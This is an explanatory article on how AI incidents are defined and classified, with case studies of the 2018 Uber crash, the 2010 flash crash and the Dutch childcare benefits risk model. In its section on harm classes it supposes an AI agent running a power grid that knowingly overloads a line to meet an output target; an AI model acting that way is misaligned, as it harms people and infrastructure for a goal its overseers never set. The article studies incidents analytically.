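# AI incidents: notable cases of misuse, misalignment and structural harm, and how they have been recorded

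## What counts as an AI incident, and the classes used to sort them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harming people, property, institutions or the environment. Some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, lists three examples on its introductory page: a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm causes a "flash crash" in a financial market, and a facial recognition system causes the arrest of an innocent person. Researchers, regulators and companies collect incidents, much as airlines do, to find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again.

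People who study AI borrowed the word "incident" from aviation without keeping aviation's distinction between incidents and accidents. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rose substantially, as the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns one of them. In AI, some people use "incident" for both harm and close calls, while others use it only for harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open.

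### Three definitions and one wrong dose

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public documents claim and do not rule on whether every claim is true. A system is "implicated" if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it, even if it was not the only or main cause. A danger that has not yet produced a specific event is recorded separately as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such submissions in the review queue, which built up because the definition of an incident was "eventy", meaning that it required a specific event.

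The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, separates harm from danger much more sharply. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the definitions that now govern the organisation's own news-based collection, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

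- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms but has not. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if luck or someone's intervention had not prevented it. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards.

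The third definition comes from AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a public repository that began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it counts an event as an incident if it is sudden, comes to public attention, amounts to a crisis, an emergency, a loss or a disruption, and does harm or could do so.

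Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend drug doses, and the model recommends ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. A nurse notices and corrects the dose, and the patient is not harmed.

Under the OECD's definitions, this is a hazard. It would be an incident only if the correction had delayed treatment long enough to harm the patient, since indirect harm also counts under those definitions.

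In the AI Incident Database, whether the wrong dose counts as an incident depends on whether the nurse is part of the AI system. Atherton and McGregor's guide accepts near harm only where something outside the system broke the chain of events, so a built-in safeguard that works does not qualify. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down is usually not a near harm. Near harms include a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power and a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim sends the money. The nurse seems to play much the same role as the bank employee, which makes the wrong dose an incident. But the guide also lets an "AI system" include human operators and organisational workflows. If the hospital installed the model on the condition that a nurse checks every dose, she is arguably part of the system, and her catching the error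 is a safeguard working as designed. The text supports either reading, though the bank example suggests that editors would lean towards including the case if somebody had documented it publicly.

A tenfold overdose error that a nurse corrects and notes in the ward's log is probably not an incident under AIAAIC's definition. The definition accepts potential harm, and the error is sudden enough, but it never becomes public and is hard to describe as a disruption or a crisis.

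These choices greatly affect the totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the OECD's monitor. More than a third of the OECD's records are therefore hazards, which the OECD does not call incidents. The monitor also scans the news automatically, so its size reflects its method as well as its definition. Anyone who combines the collections has to choose one definition. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records from all three, keeps only harm that occurred.

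Near misses can reveal the same faults as disasters, with much less harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle, and that the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. But near misses are hard to delimit. Almost any software error could have hurt somebody in some setting, and a collection that admitted all of them would be useless. The AI Incident Database tries to limit what counts by requiring a credible chain of events and an outside intervention. Lawmakers have mostly kept to harm that happened, because their definitions carry reporting duties.

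The definitions also differ on whether an incident has to be sudden. If the hospital's model instead gave slightly low doses to one group of patients for two years before a statistician noticed that they were doing worse than they should, the OECD's phrase "circumstance or series of events" would cover it. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Atherton and McGregor would require a "traceable episode", dated from the first documented harm, and would class the pattern as an issue if a study showed it without identifying any cases. AIAAIC's definition, read literally, excludes the slow version, but its repository also collects issues and controversies and could include it as one of those. A collection that strictly required suddenness would tend to miss harms that build up through routine decisions.

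### From two classes to four

For some years, people usually classed AI incidents as either misuse, where a person used AI to do something bad, or accidents, where a system behaved in a way that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both classes cover only the last step before the harm, the culprit or the faulty machine, when the chain of causes is often much longer.

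Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an example from outside AI, the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term "structural perspective" for looking at such causes, and compare it to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche. Influence runs in both directions: AI can change people's incentives, and existing incentives can make people build or use AI dangerously. A cause is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

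*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, kept misuse and structure as classes and in effect split "accident" in two. The paper is about severe future harms, but its classes are meant to apply to harm from AI in general. They are distinguished by who intended what.

- Misuse: did a person mean to cause the harm? Here a user instructs the system to do damage, against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking infrastructure.
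- Misalignment: did the system pursue something that its developer did not intend? Shah and colleagues say that such a system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. They stretch "knowingly" a long way, to cover biases picked up in training and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide.
- Mistake: did the system fail at what people wanted from it, with no ill intent and no stray goal? Their example is an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions by itself) that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance.
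- Structural harm: did the harm come out of the way several people, organisations or systems interact, so that correcting any single one of them would not have prevented it?

Two of these borders are hard to apply to real events. If the grid agent had the maintenance record and overloaded the line anyway to meet an output target, the same burnt-out line would count as misalignment. Only someone with access to the agent's logs could tell the difference, and news reports seldom contain that evidence. For past cases, it is more practical to ask whether the system pursued a goal that nobody gave it or failed at one it was given. The definition of misuse is also too narrow, because it assumes a well-meaning developer and so excludes a company or government that builds a system to do harm. Atherton and McGregor define misuse more broadly, as any intentional use of AI to cause or facilitate harm,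 which is more useful for sorting incidents.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. Judged by the four questions, the crash looks like a mistake, because nobody wanted to hurt her and the car was pursuing only the goal its engineers had set.

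Eleven months after the crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that later investigations had found the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators had at first blamed brittle computer vision.

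The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its conclusions in November 2019, twenty months after the death. It named the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers as contributing causes, and attributed both to a poor safety culture.

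So the mistake had organisational causes. But the crash was not purely structural by Shah and colleagues' test, because an attentive driver might well have prevented it. The structural perspective does explain how one person's attention became the last safeguard on a public road.

### The quarrel over "accident"

Crashes like this one are why some researchers dislike the word "accident", which had become a standard label. An early scheme in the AI Incident Database applied it to 72 incidents. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity, but its argument also applies to smaller harms. Krueger wrote that "accident" absolves people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to do damage. Most of what worries him fits neither word, because it involves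 somewhat selfish people, under competitive pressure, taking an obvious risk that they do not take seriously enough. He expects this of any technology with large side effects on third parties unless regulation prevents it.

People who replied disagreed about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth said he associates it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents tend to happen. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, thought Krueger had it backwards. He said people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents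 leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Shah and Byrnes seem to have the stronger argument about the word itself, at least for technology that companies put on the market. But Krueger later clarified that he mainly objected to the dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that "accident vs. misuse" is a bad one for existential risk. Byrnes gave the example of two countries at war that each direct an AI system to help them win. Both systems do as they are told and the crossfire kills everyone, yet he would not necessarily call either side a bad actor.

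Adding a third class, "structural", does not remove the overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Whittlestone and a co-author, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Its example is the Uber crash, which had structural causes but could also pass for an accident. A commenter objected to calling the crash an accident, arguing that engineers who disable an emergency brake must realise the car will probably be less safe. The discussion below the post also produced a finer scale, taken from law, for cases between malice and bad luck: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (nobody could have been expected to know). If the commenter is right about what the engineers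 realised, their decision was reckless, and the label "mistake" fits only what the car did.

Shah and colleagues also acknowledge the overlap, writing that their classes are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive and were drawn up to group harms that call for similar remedies. That is a good reason to use the classes as questions about an incident, even if they work poorly as separate categories. In the wrong-dose case, an investigator could ask four questions. Did somebody tamper with the model? Had it learned to pursue a target of its own, such as shorter stays, even when that harmed patients? Did it misread the patient's weight? Had the hospital, under pressure to cut costs, let its pharmacists go, so that one tired nurse was the only check left? More than one answer could be yes, and each yes calls for a different repair: tighter access, different training, better testing, or a change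 in how hospitals pay for safety.

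## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and made up the loss over the next ten. During the recovery, hundreds of stocks and funds sold for absurd prices, some for a penny, before returning to normal. The event became known as the "flash crash" and is the usual example of harm from automated systems that react to one another.

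Two federal regulators investigated the crash together: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. Their staffs published preliminary findings after twelve days and a full joint report on 1 October 2010, almost five months after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). Berman (2010), an SEC adviser involved in the inquiry, explained the delay in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. The CFTC needed only a few weeks to collect the futures data because all the trading took place on one exchange. The SEC had to combine records from many exchanges, each with its own formats, and did not have them in a single database until mid-August.

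### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

Investors were already nervous that day. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, recalled in the statement *Crash Cart* that economic news from Europe was getting worse and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. The main share indices had fallen more than 4% before the sudden drop began, according to the joint report.

The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index, or protect themselves against a fall in it, without trading the shares. At the start of the day, buyers had standing offers for about 100,000 contracts. That number fell below 50,000 by mid-afternoon and to 15,000 by 2:40. Berman noted that traders could easily have missed this, because offers close to the current price stayed steady for most of the day while those further away disappeared.

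*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's account of what followed. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. It used a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

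At first, buyers absorbed the selling. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and hold very little for long. Others were investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis that had become cheap while selling the matching shares, or a fund that tracks the index, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had fallen to about 1,000 contracts.

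At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual stocks had not yet reached their lowest prices. Many trading firms now hit limits they had set on losses and price moves. Firms told the investigators that they could not tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was wrong. They could not trade on bad data, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the data was good, so many cut back or stopped. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point, and Berman calculated that $25 million of buying at that price would have absorbed the sales that followed. Without that buying, the stock fell further and was down 36% before it rebounded.

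Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a price fell below a certain level. By 3:08 most prices had returned to their earlier levels.

The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) put the sell-off at $1 trillion. That number is a poor measure of the harm, because most of the loss existed only on paper and lasted less than half an hour. The people who lost money were those who sold near the bottom, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. The crash also damaged confidence, which is harder to measure.

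### How trading volume sped up the sale

A rule that ties sales to volume is normally cautious. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price. The rule fails when traders repeatedly resell the same contracts to each other, because volume then rises without any new buyers who want to keep them.

Suppose ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume starts by selling 900. Suppose also that its buyers are fast traders who do not want to hold the contracts, so they sell them to other fast traders, and each contract changes hands ten times within the minute. The 900 contracts add 9,000 to the volume, so the program sells more in the next minute.

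| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Volume those contracts create | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 9,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 17,100 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 2,439 | 24,390 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 3,095 | 30,950 | 40,950 |

After four minutes the program has sold 8,144 contracts, whereas it would have sold 3,600 at a steady 900 a minute. Ordinary investors want no more contracts than they did at the start.

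If each contract changes hands *n* times, every contract sold in one minute adds 0.09 × *n* contracts to the next minute's sale. If every buyer keeps what he buys, *n* is 1 and the pace stays below 1,000 contracts a minute. If *n* is 10, the pace levels off at 9,000 a minute, ten times the starting pace. If *n* is above about 11, the sale accelerates until the order runs out or something stops the market.

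Real markets are less tidy, because falling prices attract some buyers and frighten off others. But *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014), a set of lecture slides by one of Kirilenko's co-authors, described the same loop, in which "hot potato" trading among fast firms sped up a sale whose pace was tied to 9% of trading volume. The real program sold an average of roughly 2,700 contracts a minute up to the halt. Berman concluded that, without any limit on price or time, the order went through much faster than might have been expected and long-term buyers could not keep up.

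### What the trading records show about the fast traders

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buying and selling accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They counted accounts that bought and sold all day but held little as intermediaries, and classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders.

Those 16 accounts made up about 29% of trading volume on the day of the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. All the intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000, while the order was to sell 75,000. So the fast traders could absorb only a small part of the sale before they had to resell it. Shortly before the halt they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, accepting whatever bids were available instead of waiting for buyers to come to them, and the price fell considerably further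 as they did.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested a popular explanation of the crash, that high-frequency traders had panicked or otherwise changed their behaviour. They compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. For high-frequency traders the relationship was statistically the same during the fall as on the three days before, but for the slower intermediaries it changed.

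On the days before the crash, the fast traders tended to take the last good offers before a price moved, leaving slower traders with worse ones. They did about 34% of the aggressive selling at the best available price, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before that price dropped. Just after the drop, their share was 15%. They did much the same on 6 May.

Kirilenko and colleagues first circulated their working paper in 2010 under the same main title as the published article. In a May 2014 revision, they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published abstract, they dropped that sentence and reported only that these traders' trading pattern did not change. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since the records omit orders that failed to execute and the researchers say that their comparison of holdings and prices does not establish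 causes. The article is also not an independent check on the regulators, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

The SEC staff found something similar in the stock market, using a different group of 17 high-frequency firms. These firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded, about as much as on surrounding days, and took as many offers as they supplied. In Berman's words, they "did ride that wave down". After 2:45 their activity fell considerably.

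### The exchange's objection and the case against Navinder Sarao

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, defended the mutual fund company's sale as a legitimate hedge on the day the joint report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. More than half of the order went through while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales.

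These figures are a good reason not to blame the seller alone, but they are weaker evidence in the sale's defense than they seem. Total volume includes all the hot-potato trading, which makes any single seller's share look small. Kirilenko and colleagues give a more useful comparison. During the fall, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the program sold about 35,000 in the same period. The program's low share in the last minutes is also roughly what its rule would produce when volume rises quickly. If volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts in a minute, a program that sells 9% of the earlier figure sells 900, which is only 4.5% of the new one.

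The timing supports the exchange more strongly. Berman acknowledged that the individual sales did not match every price move, and said this had made investigators cautious at first. He argued that the order changed how other traders behaved and that the effect took several minutes to spread. That is plausible, but much harder to prove than a direct effect on the price. In their survey of the dispute, Kirilenko and colleagues describe research into other possible causes: one group found abnormal patterns in the order flow hours before the crash, and another argued that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and the matching fund may have broken down.

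In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested a different suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. US prosecutors accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would see supply or demand that did not exist. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time because he had helped them identify other cheats.

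The US government held Sarao partly responsible for the crash, but some financial experts disagree, according to Slashdot's *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?*, a summary of a New York Post article. In his last two hours of trading that day, he bought and sold 62,077 contracts, worth $3.4 billion. He logged off at 2:40 New York time, about a minute before the market plunged, though his false orders may have helped to reduce demand from buyers beforehand. His guilty plea does not settle how much of the fall he caused, because it was part of an agreement with prosecutors and no court had to test the question.

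The case shows how much an early investigation can miss. Two weeks after the crash, Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate on behalf of the exchange that its review of the trading had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity.

### A structural case, and perhaps not an AI one

The crash fits the idea of structural harm better than most events. The fund company was protecting its investments, the fast traders were doing what they did every day, and the firms that stopped trading did so out of caution. Chilton said "there was no one culprit". The AI Incident Database's example of "a trading algorithm" that causes a flash crash makes the event sound simpler than it was, since the same program would probably have done little damage in a market with plenty of buyers.

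A price limit on the sale might well have prevented this crash, much as an attentive driver might have saved Elaine Herzberg. But it would not have protected a market with so few buyers from the next large order, so the structural explanation still seems better. If Sarao's orders contributed, there was also some deliberate wrongdoing, though he was trying to make money and nothing suggests that he wanted a crash.

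A more basic objection is that none of this was artificial intelligence. The program at the centre of the event set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and it neither learned from data nor made predictions. The high-frequency firms' programs were more complex, but their code is private, and the regulators' explanation does not depend on how complex they were.

The objection seems right about the sell program. If only systems that learn or infer count as AI, the crash doesn't belong on a list of AI incidents. It is still worth studying alongside them, because the loop requires only programs that respond to each other faster than people can intervene. More capable programs might avoid this failure by detecting that trading volume was no longer a sign of buyers. They might also create loops that are harder to foresee, because nobody has written out the programs'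 rules in advance. The 2010 crash doesn't show which is more likely.

### Circuit breakers, an audit trail and later crashes

Regulators first tried to make all trading in a stock pause at the same time. In 2010 each firm had its own trading pauses, which began at different times and left some traders in the market without the usual buyers. Within months the SEC approved a trial of "circuit breakers", which paused trading in a stock across the exchanges if its price moved 10% or more in five minutes. The trial began with the S&P 500 stocks and soon covered the Russell 1000 and a number of funds. By October 2010 the circuit breakers had paused trading in about a dozen stocks. A later system, "limit up/limit down", keeps trades within a band around recent prices, which prevents a stock from selling for a penny when the usual buyers have left.

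The other reform was meant to speed up investigations. In 2012 the SEC voted to require a consolidated audit trail, a single system for tracking trades across 13 stock exchanges, 10 options markets and more than 200 brokers, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings*. Berman had said that with such a system he could have explained the crash a few months earlier. He also hoped that building it would force firms to fix their records, which would give them more confidence in their data when prices moved quickly.

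Sudden crashes and surges continued. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and fell back within minutes, in a market where the new pauses for stocks did not apply. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that such events may belong to a "new normal". The stock market was hit again on 24 August 2015, this time with limit up/limit down in force. A letter in the SEC's files discusses an analysis of how the price limits affected options and futures linked to the stocks that day. If a stock pauses while funds and options based on it keep trading, people who trade them lose the price they rely on, and uncertainty about prices drove many firms out of the market in 2010.

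## Automated fraud scoring in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the late 2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated large numbers of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay all the childcare benefit they had received. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused, mostly from low-income families. From 2013, a self-learning model helped to decide which applications officials checked. The case has become a standard example of algorithmic harm, although the false accusations began before the model was introduced and people still dispute how much of the damage it caused.

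Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report published that year by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, pays in advance and checks later, so a mistake in an application can leave parents owing money.

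### A model finished in one weekend

On 21 April 2013, Dutch television reported that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The benefits office was already planning a risk model with the consultancy Deloitte. Four days after the broadcast, the head of the tax authority and two benefits officials decided to speed up the work. A 2024 inquiry into fraud policy by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, found that staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April. The team leader testified that nobody had written a functional design or assessed the effect on privacy.

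The Dutch finance ministry explained the model in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff gave it thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model identified characteristics that were more common among the incorrect ones and gave each a weight. For example, if errors were more frequent when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, that distance raised the score. Other indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether the applicant was Dutch. A small parental contribution to the cost often raised the score a lot, and low-income parents pay the smallest contributions.

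The training examples had two weaknesses. An application that an official had rejected over a missing document presumably counted as incorrect, so the model partly learned who had trouble with paperwork. The later examples also included applications that the model had selected. If officials mostly check poor single parents, they will find most errors in that group. The benefits office added some randomly chosen applications, which helps, but Deloitte warned in 2016 that the office was not retraining the model regularly. The Dutch unemployment agency took more care with its own risk models a few years later. It randomly selected 30% of the claimants it sent to its checkers and did not tell them which ones the model had picked.

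Every month the model gave each draft decision a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. An employee told the data protection authority that this meant the top 100, but officials handled 26,054 selected childcare cases from 2014 to November 2019, or about 370 a month.

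A high score delayed the first payment on a new claim, sometimes by several months, or held back an increase on an existing one, while an official asked for documents and decided the case. It did not itself stop anyone's benefit. The official could see neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This may have kept some officials from assuming fraud, but it also kept them from noticing that the reason was poor.

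### Nationality and its stand-in

The model's nationality indicator recorded only whether a claimant was Dutch, and Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. The finance ministry said the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, foreign claimants had more trouble with the forms. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

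The data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the model's nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to benefit depends partly on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that and instead used whether a person had Dutch nationality, a much cruder measure. Amnesty went further and called the indicator racial profiling. In a passage quoted by DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), it argued that the indicator revealed an assumption that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud or crime.

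*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022, compared all recipients from 2015 to 2019 with the childcare claimants whom officials checked after selection.

| | Selected claimants | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

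The last row, the age of a person's citizen service number, is another indicator in the model. The Dutch state gives every resident this number, usually at birth, and the model's privacy assessment said its age was measured to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The number's age was therefore a proxy for nationality, so nationality would still have affected the scores even if the nationality question had been deleted. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines a proxy as a feature correlated with something else, such as a postal code that correlates with ethnicity.

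The ministry argued in its analysis that no single indicator could get anyone selected, and that a selected person who differed on one characteristic would probably still have scored high. The second claim is probably true of most people selected, but it is an inference from group averages and may not hold for claimants near the cut-off, whose selection could depend on a few points.

### All or nothing

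The consequences of being selected depended on a legal rule unrelated to the model. Ministerie van Financiën (2022) told parliament that, until the end of 2019, the benefits office applied the law so strictly that an official could stop and reclaim a family's benefit because some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in benefit cases, upheld this reading until October 2019.

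Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it. The family receives €9,000 and should pay the other €1,000 itself, but pays only €800. Under a proportional rule, the benefit would cover 90% of the €9,800 the provider received, or €8,820, and the family would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it had to repay the full €9,000, fifty times as much.

The law required the benefits office to send a request for information and then a reminder before it stopped a benefit. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the government published in January 2024, counted 10,181 childcare cases in which the benefit ended after the model selected them. In 6,699 of these cases, officials had sent a request but no reminder. Some parents had sent documents that the office lost or failed to record.

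The office also labelled 2,023 of the 20,022 selected childcare claimants as having acted with intent or gross negligence. People with this label could be refused a personal payment plan, and sometimes a large debt was enough for the office to apply it. A small error could therefore leave a family with a large debt that they had to repay faster because of its size.

### Who established the facts, and when

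The national ombudsman criticised the office's approach as disproportionately harsh in 2017, four years after the model's launch. The data protection authority received a tip about the use of nationality in April 2017. The tax authority replied in July that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks, but the director of benefits corrected this answer in April 2019. The data protection authority's report came out in July 2020, the same month the office formally abandoned the model.

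A parliamentary committee published the best-known findings in December 2020, under the title *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It concluded that the system had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and in 2022 fined it another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

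The debts varied widely. Among the childcare cases that the model selected, the median change to a year's provisional benefit was a cut of €1,526, but 212 cases had cuts of more than €25,000, and the largest was €75,224. These figures cover only one of the ways people were caught up in the scandal, and they leave out penalties, collection costs and debts from other years.

The most serious allegation is that the debts led the authorities to take children from their parents. The national statistics office found that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2020. The first statistical study of the link found that affected families were often subject to child protection measures, but found no evidence that the tax authority's treatment had made these more frequent. It covered only parents whose cases had been fully assessed, so it does not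 rule out that debt led to the removal of some children.

The government began a compensation scheme in 2020 and offered recognised victims a flat payment of €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. In December 2024 it was still considering whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model.

### How much of this the model did

Parents who got into trouble before April 2013 never received a score from this model. The 2024 inquiry dates the first large reclaims with serious consequences to 2008–2010. From 2013 the model scored draft decisions every month, so many later victims had a score, but it did not necessarily lead officials to them. The office did not use the model in its checks after the end of each benefit year.

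Parents also came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used, as a special team investigated providers that it suspected of organising fraud. One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, told the inquiry that her benefit had stopped at once, without a letter or a call. She later read in her file that staff had discussed punishing all the parents who used the same provider. Officials in fraud investigations also ran their own searches for claimants by nationality, which the data protection authority found discriminatory too.

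The model appears to account for a minority of the victims. Of the 80,009 people it selected in connection with childcare or rent benefit from 2014 to 2019, the government had recognised 5,439 as victims of the childcare scandal by January 2024. That is fewer than one in five of the more than 30,000 parents recognised by then, though the 5,439 figure leaves out 2013. Amnesty itself, in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), called the model a small but important part of the scandal.

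People selected by the model may not have fared worse than those selected by other means. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office supervised by two outside professors, compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. For childcare, the other check was "high benefit, high risk", a simple rule that flagged people who claimed more than about €20,000 a year. Excluding a group chosen because they were recognised victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were victims, against 145 of 500 selected by the rule. The study found no sign that officials had treated cases selected by the model more harshly.

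This is good evidence about what happened after selection, but weak evidence about selection itself. The researchers drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so their sample could not show whether the model's cases led to stopped or reduced benefits more often. The simple rule was also a poor benchmark for fair treatment. The tax authority had borrowed it from turnover tax, where a large claim may well be suspicious, but the largest childcare benefits go to parents on low incomes. The study acknowledges that its comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable.

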